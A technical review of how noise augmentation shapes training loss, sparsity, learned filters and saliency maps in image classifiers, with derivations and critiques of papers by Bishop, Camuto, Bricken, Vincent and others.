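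Another experiment tested whether a classifier could still be fooled when its eigenvectors looked like digits. The researchers trained one with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15 and picked an eigenvector that resembled a 3. They used the weights to calculate a mask that would activate this eigenvector but not the other important ones. The mask did not look like a 3. When they added such masks to test images, accuracy fell much further than with randomly shuffled versions, and more images were misclassified as the chosen digit. Noise had made the feature look like a digit, but the classifier still responded to patterns in which a person would see no digit.

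The method can split one natural feature between several eigenvectors or merge two features into one, because eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other. The number of eigenvectors also grows quickly in deeper networks. A classifier with two bilinear layers of width 300 has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. Most image classifiers have no bilinear layers to decompose.

MNIST's black borders also make the fault that noise corrects unusually clear. In a typical photograph, the pixels at the edge vary as much as those in the middle. A classifier trained on photographs can overfit too, but its mistakes may not form a visible ring around the picture, and the noise that worked best on digits may not be the best at removing them.

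## How each kind of noise changes the training loss

Training with fresh noise on every image minimises the loss averaged over the noise. If the noise is weak and has a mean of zero, this average is roughly the loss on the clean image plus a penalty on sensitivity to pixel changes. The penalty depends on the noise's covariance matrix Σ, so white noise and patchy noise of the same strength discourage different weights. This approximation does not suit salt-and-pepper noise, because its mean is not zero and it changes pixels by large amounts.

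### The penalty for weak noise

Bishop derived the penalty for squared error. Take a network with one output y and a target t, so that the loss is ½(y − t)². Let ξ be the noise, g the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the output curves. For small ξ:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + g · ξ + ½ξᵀHξ

The last expression is half the sum of Hᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ over all pairs of pixels. Putting this into the loss and dropping every product of more than two noise values gives:

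½(y − t)² + (y − t)(g · ξ) + ½(g · ξ)² + ½(y − t)ξᵀHξ

The next step is to average over the noise. The term with a single ξ disappears because the noise has a mean of zero. The average of ξᵢξⱼ is the covariance Σᵢⱼ, so the result is:

average loss ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½gᵀΣg + ½(y − t) tr(HΣ)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term ½gᵀΣg is half the variance that the noise causes in the output, so it is never negative. For a network with several outputs, the gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix J, and the term becomes ½ tr(JΣJᵀ). Bishop assumed independent noise of equal variance at every input, but the same steps work for any Σ.

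The remaining term, ½(y − t) tr(HΣ), depends on curvature and has no lower limit, which Bishop notes makes it unsuitable as a penalty. He shows that it vanishes, to this order of approximation, at the minimum of the loss. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output that minimises squared error is the average target for each input, so the errors y − t average to zero for each input even if individual errors are large. (Bishop prints the curvature term at half the size derived here, which does not affect his conclusion.) The term is also zero if the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. It can still matter early in training or in a network too small to fit the data.

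### Class probabilities

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The network computes these probabilities, p, by exponentiating the class scores and dividing by their total. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for Gaussian noise added to the image and to every hidden layer. For noise on the image alone, with any covariance matrix, it is:

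½ tr[(diag(p) − ppᵀ) JΣJᵀ]

J now holds the gradients of the scores, diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal, and ppᵀ contains the product of every pair of probabilities. A curvature term appears again, and it vanishes if the predicted probabilities match the average labels.

With two classes, the penalty is half of p(1 − p) times the variance of the difference between their scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when each class has a probability of 50% and about 0.01 when one has 99%, so the same disturbance adds about 25 times as much penalty in the first case. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the scores less sensitive or the predictions more confident. Noise that raises both scores equally adds no penalty because it doesn't change the probabilities. Camuto and colleagues also give a simplified formula that keeps only the diagonal of the weighting matrix, but it would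 wrongly penalise such noise.

The approximation is least reliable for confident predictions. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, compared it with the exact penalty for logistic regression, a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The approximation tended to be too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. Suppose the correct class leads by 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence, and the noise changes this lead with a standard deviation of 3. The approximation gives a penalty of 0.03, but the average loss actually rises by about 0.12. Much of this increase comes from the few noise draws that reverse the prediction. An overfitted classifier is typically very confident on its training images, so the approximation probably understates how much noise raises its training loss.

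### White noise and ridge regression

If the output is a weighted sum w · x, its gradient is w and the penalty is ½wᵀΣw. For white noise, it becomes:

½σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₇₈₄²)

Statisticians call least-squares fitting with this penalty ridge regression. When the model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the loss is squared error, the penalty matches the effect of the noise exactly at any noise strength, because the higher derivatives that the approximation neglects are zero.

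The formula shows why even weak noise can remove a stray border weight. If the pixels were unrelated, ridge regression would multiply each weight by c/(c + σ²), where c is the pixel's mean squared value over the training images. A border pixel that is white in eleven of 60,000 images has a c of about 0.00018. At σ = 0.1, its weight shrinks to about 2% of its original size, while a central pixel with c = 0.25 keeps 96% of its weight.

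Real pixels are correlated, so the calculation applies to patterns of pixels rather than individual pixels. Training shrinks the weight on patterns that vary little across the images and mostly keeps it on patterns that vary a lot. In digit images, the patterns that vary most are broad strokes. This could be why noise-trained features look more like digits, although this explanation is inferred from linear models.

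*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) studies a broad class of random changes to training data in linear models. The effect depends on the mean and covariance that the changes produce. Classical noise injection adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, where each eigenvalue is the variance along one pattern. Lin and colleagues found that this uniform increase always helps to prevent overfitting to noise, but changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues can help or harm. Correlated noise can therefore harm, because it changes those relative sizes by adding more variance along some patterns than others.

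### Two neighbouring pixels

A calculation with two pixels shows how correlated noise can leave a weight almost unpenalised. Let the noise at each pixel have a standard deviation of 0.5. In one case the two noise values are independent, and in the other their correlation is 0.9. The variance of the weighted sum is:

wᵀΣw = 0.25(w₁² + w₂² + 2rw₁w₂)

where r is the correlation, 0 or 0.9.

| Weights on the two pixels | Variance under white noise | Variance under correlated noise |
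|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and −0.9 | 0.4525 | 0.0475 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.4525 | 0.8575 |

A weight on one pixel adds the same penalty to the training loss under both kinds of noise. Putting a weight of −0.9 on the neighbouring pixel as well nearly doubles the penalty under white noise, because each pixel adds its own variance. Under correlated noise, it cuts the penalty by 81%, because most of the noise cancels. When the two weights have the same sign, correlated noise adds up instead, producing the largest penalty in the table.

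The same cancellation may explain why border overfitting persisted with Perlin noise in the comparison by Pearce and colleagues. A classifier could keep a large weight on a rarely lit border pixel by putting an opposite weight on the pixel next to it. If that neighbour is also nearly always black, the extra weight makes no difference on most training images. Training with Perlin noise would then do little to remove either weight.

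This explanation is an inference, and it has a problem. A stray pen stroke often covers both pixels, and weights of 1 and −0.9 then add only 0.1 to the score, so cancelling the noise would also cancel most of what the classifier gained from the stroke. Such weights work best at the edge of a stroke, where one pixel is lit and its neighbour is dark. If the explanation is right, the border weights of a classifier trained with Perlin noise should often change sign between neighbouring pixels. Pearce and colleagues did not publish pictures that would show whether they do.

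### Scores that depend on pairs of pixels

The bilinear classifiers in that comparison multiply pixel values, so a score has the form xᵀQx. Here Q refers directly to pixels, with the embedding weights multiplied in, and has 784 rows and columns. Adding noise to the image gives:

(x + ξ)ᵀQ(x + ξ) = xᵀQx + 2xᵀQξ + ξᵀQξ

With white Gaussian noise, the part 2xᵀQξ has a mean of zero and a variance of 4σ²‖Qx‖², where ‖Qx‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Qx. The part ξᵀQξ raises the average score by σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues of Q, the same amount for every image. Its variance is 2σ⁴ times the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

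variance of the score = 4σ²‖Qx‖² + 2σ⁴(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₇₈₄²)

Since the gradient of the score is 2Qx, the variance in Bishop's penalty is the term 4σ²‖Qx‖². Each entry of Qx is a sum of products Qᵢⱼxⱼ, so this term doesn't penalize a coefficient that links two pixels if both are black in every training image. The sum of the squared eigenvalues does include such coefficients, because it equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of Q. These coefficients affect the score during training because the noise makes those pixels nonzero.

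The eigenvalue term matters more when the noise is stronger. At σ = 0.1, the multipliers 4σ² (for the gradient term) and 2σ⁴ (for the eigenvalue term) are 0.04 and 0.0002. At σ = 0.5, which is probably the default of Pearce and colleagues, they are 1 and 0.125. Relative to the gradient term, the eigenvalue term is 25 times larger at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.1, and a theory that keeps only the weak-noise penalty leaves it out.

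Correlated noise weakens the penalty on dark pixels even more than the two-pixel example suggests. For a single pattern with score λ(v · x)² and an image that is black wherever the pattern has weight, v · x = 0, and normally distributed noise gives the score a variance of 2λ²(vᵀΣv)². If the pattern has one pixel, this variance is 0.125λ² under either kind of noise. Adding a weight of −0.9 on the neighbouring pixel reduces it to 0.0045λ² under correlated noise, a factor of 28. Perlin noise is not exactly normal, so the figure is only a guide.

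The eigenvalue term also matters for how many patterns a person has to examine. One eigenvalue of 1 and four eigenvalues of 0.25 have the same total, but their sums of squares are 1 and 0.25. White noise therefore penalizes many small eigenvalues less than a few large ones with the same total. Consistent with this, Pearce and colleagues report in an appendix that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors.

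Weight decay has the opposite tendency, at least in a simplified calculation. A hidden unit needs two sets of input weights and an output weight to produce the score λ(v · x)², where the pattern v has length one. The smallest sum of the squares of these weights is 3λ^(2/3) for positive λ. This sum is 3 for one pattern with λ = 1, but the total is about 4.8 for four patterns with λ = 0.25 each. Penalising the squared weights therefore favours fewer patterns, which matches the appendix's results for weight decay.

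Both calculations are inferences about the loss, not measurements of trained classifiers. They omit the gradient term, which also changes the eigenvalues, and the weight-decay calculation also omits the embedding and the sharing of hidden units between digits. The published measurements are for the 512 embedded values, whose eigenvalues differ from those of the pixel matrix.

### Why salt-and-pepper noise doesn't fit the weak-noise formula

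Salt-and-pepper noise changes a pixel of value x by p(½ − x) on average, so the first-order term in the expansion of the loss does not disappear. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives this expansion. The first-order term is the sum over pixels of p(½ − x) times the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel. The next term multiplies the loss's second derivative at each pixel by p(½ − x + x²)/2, which is half the mean squared change.

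Wiemann and colleagues call the first of these terms a Jacobian regularisation because its upper bound grows with the size of the gradient. But the term approximates how much the loss changes when the image loses a fraction p of its contrast, so it can be positive or negative. Training can reduce it by making the loss fall as the image fades, without making the gradient smaller. Camuto and colleagues looked for a consistently positive term in their analysis, reasoning that a regulariser whose sign changes from batch to batch doesn't give training a constant objective.

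For Gaussian noise, Wiemann and colleagues obtain only a second-derivative term, which they call a curvature penalty. The second derivative of the loss contains the squared gradient of the output as well as the output's own curvature, so their penalty includes Bishop's Jacobian penalty. It therefore differs less from the Jacobian effect of impulse noise, with which they contrast it, than one would expect from the names.

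They also drop the products of changes at different pixels because these are proportional to p², not p. This omission can be serious for MNIST's dark images. In an all-black image with p = 0.1, the average product for two pixels is 0.0025, while the mean squared change at one pixel is 0.05. But the sum has 613,872 terms for pairs of different pixels and only 784 for single pixels. If the loss depends only on total brightness, all the second derivatives are equal, and the dropped terms total 39 times the retained ones.

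Lowering p makes the jumps in salt-and-pepper noise rarer but not smaller, so it does not solve the problem. For a black pixel, the average of every higher power of the change is p/2, the same as the mean squared change, so there is no general reason to stop the expansion after two terms. For Gaussian noise, the average fourth power is 3σ⁴, which becomes negligible compared with σ² as the noise weakens.

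Comparing whole pixel replacements is more accurate. If p is so small that the noise rarely changes more than one pixel, each pixel adds p times the difference between two losses. One is the average of the losses with that pixel set to black and to white, and the other is the loss on the clean image. At p = 0.1, though, the noise replaces about 78 pixels of a digit. Several white specks can then resemble a stroke, even if none of them would affect the prediction alone.

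For a weighted sum and squared error, the noise's mean and variance still determine the expected loss exactly. On a black background with p = 0.1, the noise shifts the average output by 0.05 times the sum of the weights and adds a variance of 0.0475 times the sum of their squares, about the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.22. By this calculation, salt-and-pepper noise should shrink stray border weights about as well as Gaussian noise of similar strength.

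The poor result that Pearce and colleagues report for salt-and-pepper noise must then have another cause, such as the brightness shift, false strokes or a badly chosen p.

### Dropout ignores dark pixels

Wager and colleagues analysed a related kind of noise, input dropout, which sets each input to zero with probability δ and divides the others by 1 − δ to keep the mean unchanged. They showed that for logistic regression, any noise that leaves the mean unchanged adds a penalty that does not depend on the labels. Salt-and-pepper noise changes the mean, so part of its effect depends on whether the resulting brightness shift favours the correct class.

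For input dropout, the approximate penalty on the weight wⱼ is:

½ × δ/(1 − δ) × wⱼ² × the sum over all images of p(1 − p)xⱼ²

Here p is again a predicted probability. An image in which pixel j is black adds nothing to the sum, because replacing zero with zero has no effect. For the border pixel that is white in eleven images, only those eleven contribute, and with δ = 0.5 and equally uncertain predictions, their contribution is proportional to 11. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 changes the pixel in all 60,000 images, so the corresponding figure is 60,000 × 0.1² = 600.

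Wager and colleagues regard dropout's lighter penalty on rare inputs as an advantage in tasks such as document classification, where a rare word can be highly informative. They tested this in a simulation with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, a classifier trained with dropout was correct on 73% of the test cases with an active useful input, compared with 66% for one trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test cases, accuracy was 55% with dropout and 53% with the ordinary penalty.

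The border pixels of MNIST are rare inputs that mislead the classifier, so the same light penalty would preserve the weights that noise augmentation is supposed to remove. A similar argument may explain why dropout on hidden units did not fix overfitting in the experiments by Pearce and colleagues. Switching off a unit that is near zero on most images hardly changes the score. However, their networks were not logistic regressions, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

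### Smooth functions and smooth pictures

Camuto and colleagues used a Fourier transform of the function that the network computes to show that the Gaussian penalty is larger for functions with more high-frequency content. Frequency here means how rapidly the output varies with the input, not how many light-dark cycles a pattern makes across the image.

They illustrated this by training six-layer networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. When they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to every layer except the last, the networks learned functions with less high-frequency content than networks trained without noise. They interpret this as less overfitting. But the high frequencies were part of the target function, so the experiment also shows that noise can suppress detail that a network should learn.

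Camuto and colleagues also tested whether the penalty accounts for most of the noise's effect. Using SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they trained some networks with noise and others with the calculated penalty instead. The two groups had similar test losses throughout training. The noise again went into several layers, so layers closer to the output received more of the penalty, because a late layer's derivative affects the sensitivity to noise injected at every earlier point. Noise augmentation adds noise only to the image.

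A smooth function can have weights that look rough. In a linear classifier, white noise adds the same penalty to the training loss whether the weights on two neighbouring pixels are 1 and 1, which looks smooth, or 1 and −1, which looks like speckle. White noise removes speckle only if the speckle does little to help the classifier fit the training images. Perlin noise, which is smooth, penalises the smooth pair more than the speckled one, so it can favour rough weights.

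### Averages and individual draws

All these formulas describe an average over the noise, but in practice each training step uses one draw per image. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2021), Camuto, Wang and colleagues found that when noise is added to a network's activations, this randomness makes the weight updates vary asymmetrically, with occasional very large deviations. The resulting bias degraded performance in their experiments, so the randomness can do harm even when the average penalty is useful.

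Adding the penalty to the loss directly, as Bishop proposed in 1995, avoids the randomness. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) takes this approach for noise inside a network, because excessive noise slows learning and reduces performance. In its analysis, additive Gaussian noise is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights and doesn't encourage the network to divide into separate modules. Noise whose variance grows with a unit's activity leads to different penalties.

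A calculated penalty may also not reproduce all of noise's effects on features. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) report that training with the Jacobian penalty alone produced neither the sparse activations nor the edge-like patterns that training with actual noise did.

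## Why noisy training makes hidden units sparse and specialised

The Jacobian penalty uses slopes at the clean image, so it misses abrupt changes in a unit's behaviour at nearby inputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common kind of hidden unit, adds a constant called the bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope changes abruptly where the total crosses zero, and noise can push the total across that point, switching the unit on or off. Bricken and colleagues worked out how this switching affects the training loss and found that noise favours units that are usually off, have totals far above zero when they are on, and respond to distinct parts of the data.

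### Noise at a unit's threshold

Their main model is an autoencoder with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce a clean image from a noisy copy. White Gaussian noise on the image changes a hidden unit's total by a normally distributed amount. The standard deviation of this change is s = σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the unit's squared weights. The effect on the unit's output depends on how far the clean total is from zero:

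| Total without noise | Average change in output | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0.01s | 0.01s² |
| −s | 0.08s | 0.08s² |
| 0 | 0.40s | 0.50s² |
| s | 0.08s | 0.76s² |
| 2s | 0.01s | 0.96s² |

Noise raises a unit's average output because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero but lets positive ones through. This increase is largest when the total before noise is zero, and it shrinks as that total moves away from zero in either direction. The mean squared change in output is close to zero when the total before noise is far below zero, so a unit passes on the least noise when it is off. When the total is far above zero, the mean squared change approaches the full variance of the noise.

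A unit that never turns on contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has to balance blocking noise against letting signal through. Larger weights do not help, because they increase the noise as much as the signal. A better solution is a set of weights that matches a pattern that appears strongly in some images, with a negative bias that keeps the unit off for the rest.

The units also affect one another. Let r be the error of a reconstructed pixel without noise, and ξ the change that noise causes in the reconstruction. The average squared error is:

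r² − 2r × (mean of ξ) + (mean of ξ²)

Since ξ is a weighted sum of the changes in all the hidden units, its square includes a product for every pair of units. Two units with identical weights receive identical noise. If both are always on and feed the same pixel with an output weight of 1, they give it a noise variance of 4s², compared with 2s² if their weight vectors were at right angles. Training can thus reduce the loss by giving units distinct patterns, which Bricken and colleagues call specialisation.

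The middle term can be positive or negative, depending on r, so the argument for a wide margin around zero is looser than the argument for keeping units off. The benefit of specialisation depends on the covariance of the noise. If the noise were spatially correlated, units covering neighbouring areas would still receive similar disturbances, so dividing the image between them would remove less of the shared noise. Bricken and colleagues did not test spatially correlated noise.

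### Why the Jacobian penalty did not have the same effect

A ReLU that is off has a slope of zero whether its total is just below the threshold or far below it, so the Jacobian penalty is the same in both cases. However, the mean squared change that noise causes in the unit's output falls from about 0.50s² at the threshold to 0.01s² at −2s. A slightly lower bias usually leaves the same units on and the penalty unchanged, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't push the biases to be more negative.

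This explanation is an inference from the formula. Bricken and colleagues object more generally that the penalty is valid only for weak noise and doesn't predict how the weights should change. But in an appendix they use the same approximation to argue for sparsity, because units that are off add nothing to the penalty. Both points can be true if the penalty favours sparse networks but doesn't lead training towards them. Bricken and colleagues report that the experiment with the Jacobian penalty failed, but they give no measurements.

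### Edge detectors in an autoencoder

To test the theory, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 10,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. Some received the pixels and others embeddings, which are lists of 256 numbers that a network pretrained on ImageNet had computed from each image. In the embedding experiment, stronger noise made activations sparser, meaning fewer units were on for any one image. The units' biases settled at nearly the same negative value, and replacing all 10,000 biases with one shared number hardly changed the results.

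At that stage of training, no unit was dead (off for every image). Dead units make the activations look sparse, but they only make the network smaller, and the remaining units may be no more selective.

When the autoencoders were trained on pixels without noise, their weights looked random. With noise of σ = 0.1, the weights began to form recognisable patterns, which were clearest between σ = 0.3 and σ = 1.5. Some were Gabor filters, short striped patches that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Others had a centre-surround pattern, a spot inside a ring of the opposite sign. Cells in the retina and visual cortex respond to similar patterns.

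Bricken and colleagues judged this resemblance by eye, from pictures of the units that responded most to a few chosen images. They also tried to measure specialisation, but standard measures such as cosine similarity gave better scores to the random-looking weights of the network trained without noise. Their measurements did confirm the prediction that a fresh disturbance would cause less shared variation between units in networks trained with more noise.

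### Sparse classifiers and a failure in AlexNet

The effect on classifiers was weaker. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers with one hidden layer on the CIFAR-10 embeddings for 800 epochs with noise, then reduced the noise to zero over another 800. Validation accuracy was 94.3% with an initial σ of 0.1 or 0.3, compared with 93.4% without noise. The share of active units fell from 66% without noise to 55% at σ = 0.1 and 45% at σ = 0.3. Bricken and colleagues suggest that classification needs less sparsity than reconstruction because the network only has to separate ten classes, so interference between units does less damage.

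This noise was added to the embeddings rather than the photographs. A pretrained network had already extracted the useful patterns from the pixels, so the gain of 0.9 percentage points is only weak evidence about noise augmentation of images.

The link between noise and sparsity also appeared on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, and in networks with 100 to 100,000 hidden units. Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, had the same effect, as did what the appendix calls multiplicative salt-and-pepper noise. Because other kinds of noise also make activations sparse, sparsity alone can't explain why Gaussian noise did best in the comparison by Pearce and colleagues.

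The type of hidden unit made more difference. According to the main text, sigmoid and tanh units did not become sparse. Their output levels off at both high and low total inputs, so noise affects them less when they are strongly on as well as when they are strongly off. But the appendix reports that sigmoid units did become sparser on CIFAR-10 pixels, though less so than ReLUs and without forming edge detectors.

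The theory also does not easily explain why, with plain gradient descent, a low learning rate or large batches prevented the additional sparsity on embeddings, though not on pixels. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the noise cancelling out over many images. Yet their three loss terms are averages over the noise, so a larger batch should estimate them more accurately, not remove them. The training algorithm evidently has an effect that the loss terms do not capture.

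The clearest failure was in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by three ordinary layers. Bricken and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with noisy pixels for 1,000 epochs, phased the noise out over 500 and trained on clean images for another 2,000. All the networks classified the training images perfectly, but validation accuracy was only about 62% after noisy training (54% to 65%, depending on the noise strength), compared with 82% without noise.

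AlexNet's activations were sparser after noisy training, but only because many units had died. Changing the training algorithm eliminated the dead units without restoring accuracy, so they were probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are incompatible with noisy training. Adding the noise after those layers instead of to the pixels reduced validation accuracy less, but it still fell to between 70% and 76%. The weakest noise they tried, σ = 0.5, is strong if the pixels run from 0 to 1, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from milder noise.

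### How the kind of noise shapes denoising filters

Edge detectors had appeared in denoising networks long before this work. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) trained autoencoders on 12 by 12 patches of natural photographs and plotted each hidden unit's weights as an image, called a filter. In a network with 200 hidden units, the filters had no visible structure when training used little or no noise. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 produced Gabor filters, which detect edges. Shrinking the weights through weight decay did not have the same effect as noise and produced only blobs at each of the ten strengths tested.

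Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels also produced Gabor filters, though slightly less localised ones. Masking noise, which sets a random share of pixels to zero, produced a mixture of edge detectors and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes across the patch). On MNIST, the filters changed from random patterns and small blobs to strokes and loops as masking increased. Vincent and colleagues reason that a network must combine evidence from a larger area when more pixels are missing.

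They then used the denoising networks as starting points for digit classifiers with three hidden layers, which they trained further on clean images. They chose the strength of each kind of noise using separate validation images, so the following error rates compare the kinds of noise more fairly than if they had used a single arbitrary strength.

| Noise in the denoising stage | Upright digits | Rotated digits | Digits on a random background |
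|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46% | 10.30% | 11.28% |
| Masking | 2.84% | 9.53% | 10.30% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 2.66% | 9.33% | 10.03% |
| Gaussian | 2.61% | 8.86% | 11.73% |

Salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise worked about equally well on upright digits. Gaussian noise was slightly better on rotated digits, within the margin of error, but clearly worse on digits with a random background. Giving the replaced pixels more weight in the reconstruction loss reduced the salt-and-pepper error rates to 2.48%, 8.76% and 8.52%. Salt-and-pepper noise is therefore not generally a poor way to learn digit features, although these figures measure accuracy, not how easily a person can interpret the filters.

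Spatially correlated noise can leave its own pattern in the weights. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (Burger, Schuler and Harmeling, 2012) trained networks to remove several kinds of noise from photographs. When the noise was horizontal stripes, many of the first-layer filters contained horizontal stripes. Salt-and-pepper noise led to filters for long edges. With JPEG artefacts, the distortions left by image compression, the first-layer filters resembled the patterns that the last layer used to build the clean image. Someone looking only at the stripe filters could easily mistake a pattern in the noise for a feature of the photographs.

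Noise inside a network has a different effect from noise on its input. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, varied both in small MNIST autoencoders. With more input noise, the hidden units learned larger local patterns, while noise on their outputs led them to learn long strokes and whole segments of digits. Classifiers that started from these features did best when the autoencoder had been trained with both kinds of noise. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise deep inside a network, the earlier layers developed very large weights, which made the noise small by comparison. A network can't reduce the effect of input noise this way because it can't enlarge the pixels it receives.

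### From denoising to classification

A denoising network has to restore every pixel, so detecting the noise as well as the image is useful to it. A classifier only needs to ignore disturbances that don't affect the label. It can also discard much of the image, including edges that an autoencoder would need for reconstruction.

Vincent and colleagues used masking noise to compare the two uses of noise on the three digit datasets in the table. Learning to denoise before training on clean images reduced classification errors over a wide range of noise strengths. Noise augmentation, which feeds noisy images directly to the classifier, sometimes increased errors and otherwise reduced them only slightly. Because noise augmentation was less successful, the filters from denoising networks are weak evidence for what it does.

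Poole and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an MNIST classifier with two layers of 1,200 ReLUs. They added noise to both the pixels and the hidden units. The classifier made 154 test errors without noise, 110 with dropout, 92 with noise whose variance grew with a unit's activity, and 85 with Gaussian noise. In both layers, every kind of noise made each unit respond to fewer images and each image activate fewer units. The units' activities also became less correlated. Gaussian noise led to cleaner first-layer filters than dropout did. But because the hidden units also received noise, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from noisy images.

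### Sparse units and interpretable ones

Bricken and colleagues write in their abstract that noisy training could "potentially increase model interpretability". They also suggest that it might help remove polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, but they did not test whether it reduced the number of such units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The short history in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several studies that found polysemantic units in vision models.

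A polysemantic unit can be sparse. If 1% of the images show cats and another 1% show cars, a unit that responds to either is off for 98% of them. Replacing it with one unit for cats and one for cars would not change how many units are on for any image that shows only one of the two.

Later work suggests that noise may even preserve such mixtures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough units for every feature, where polysemantic units can't be explained in the usual way, by a shortage of units. Random starting weights can assign several features to the same unit, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can preserve that arrangement. Another review, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), adds that in Lecomte and colleagues' analysis a constant fraction of the features share a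 unit in this way. As a rough illustration, if 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 units, about 26 units would have two or more.

White noise on the image somewhat penalises first-layer units that mix patterns. A unit that adds two equally strong, orthogonal pixel patterns receives twice the noise variance of a unit with only one. Separating the patterns would lower the loss, but training that starts from a mixture may not separate them. Lecomte and colleagues proved their result for simplified networks and also observed the mechanism in trained ones, so how often it occurs in noise-trained image classifiers remains open.

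Experiments with other ways of enforcing sparsity give mixed results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active units in each group. A second language model described the texts that most activated a unit, then used only that description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model and 66.7% accurate for an equally wide model without the restriction; guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that sparsity can make units easier to describe, but the experiment used text instead of images and involved no noise.

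When Bricken and colleagues imposed a similar limit on their CIFAR-10 autoencoders, the result was much harder to interpret. The filters of the most active units looked uniformly white, and some other units had memorised individual training images. Penalising the units' activity made activations sparser either way, but it produced edge-detecting Gabor filters only when the researchers also fixed the length of each weight vector.

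Readable filters can also appear without sparsity. Burger and colleagues found many Gabor filters in a denoising network with one layer of tanh units, yet nearly all the activations were close to −1 or 1 rather than zero. Deeper networks removed noise better even though their first-layer filters looked noisier. In the largest network, however, the filters that contributed most to performance were generally easier to interpret than those that contributed least.

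Researchers can also look for sparse features without changing the network, by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this method can reveal interpretable features in vision models. But *From What to How* (2025) found that, among the features such autoencoders extracted from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, those active on more images tended to score higher for clarity. Sparser features are therefore not necessarily clearer, and the share of active units in a noise-trained classifier is a poor substitute for checking what each unit responds to.

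## Input gradients and saliency maps of noise-trained classifiers

Researchers can compute input gradients for almost any image classifier, including deep networks for photographs that have no bilinear layer to decompose. In an ordinary classifier, the gradients usually look like coloured static with a faint trace of the object. Training with Gaussian noise tends to make them look more like the object, up to a certain noise strength. But most of the evidence comes from judging the gradient images by eye, and one well-known experiment combined noise in training with more noise added afterwards.

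### Why ordinary gradients look grainy

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that class scores have tiny fluctuations that barely change the score but strongly change its gradient. They moved a photograph in small steps towards a copy with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked varied sharply from step to step. This is unsurprising in a ReLU network, because the slope of a ReLU changes abruptly.

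An invented score for a single pixel shows the effect:

s = 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 2 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −8 and 12. A saliency map would show this pixel as strongly positive, strongly negative or irrelevant, depending on an invisible change in the image.

Ripples may cause a grainy map, but Smilkov and colleagues also considered that the map may be accurate because the scattered pixels matter to the classifier. The border speckles in digit classifiers are an example, because adding marks at those pixels changes the predictions.

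### Noise in training, prediction and display

Three procedures use noise to make gradients clearer, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Procedure | When it adds noise | Changes the weights? | Changes the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | During training | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | At every prediction | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | When drawing a saliency map | No | No |

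Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the predictions. Engineers use it to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, state its guarantee. For example, if the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the average probability is 0.9 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, the prediction stays the same for any change to the image with an L2 length below 0.64.

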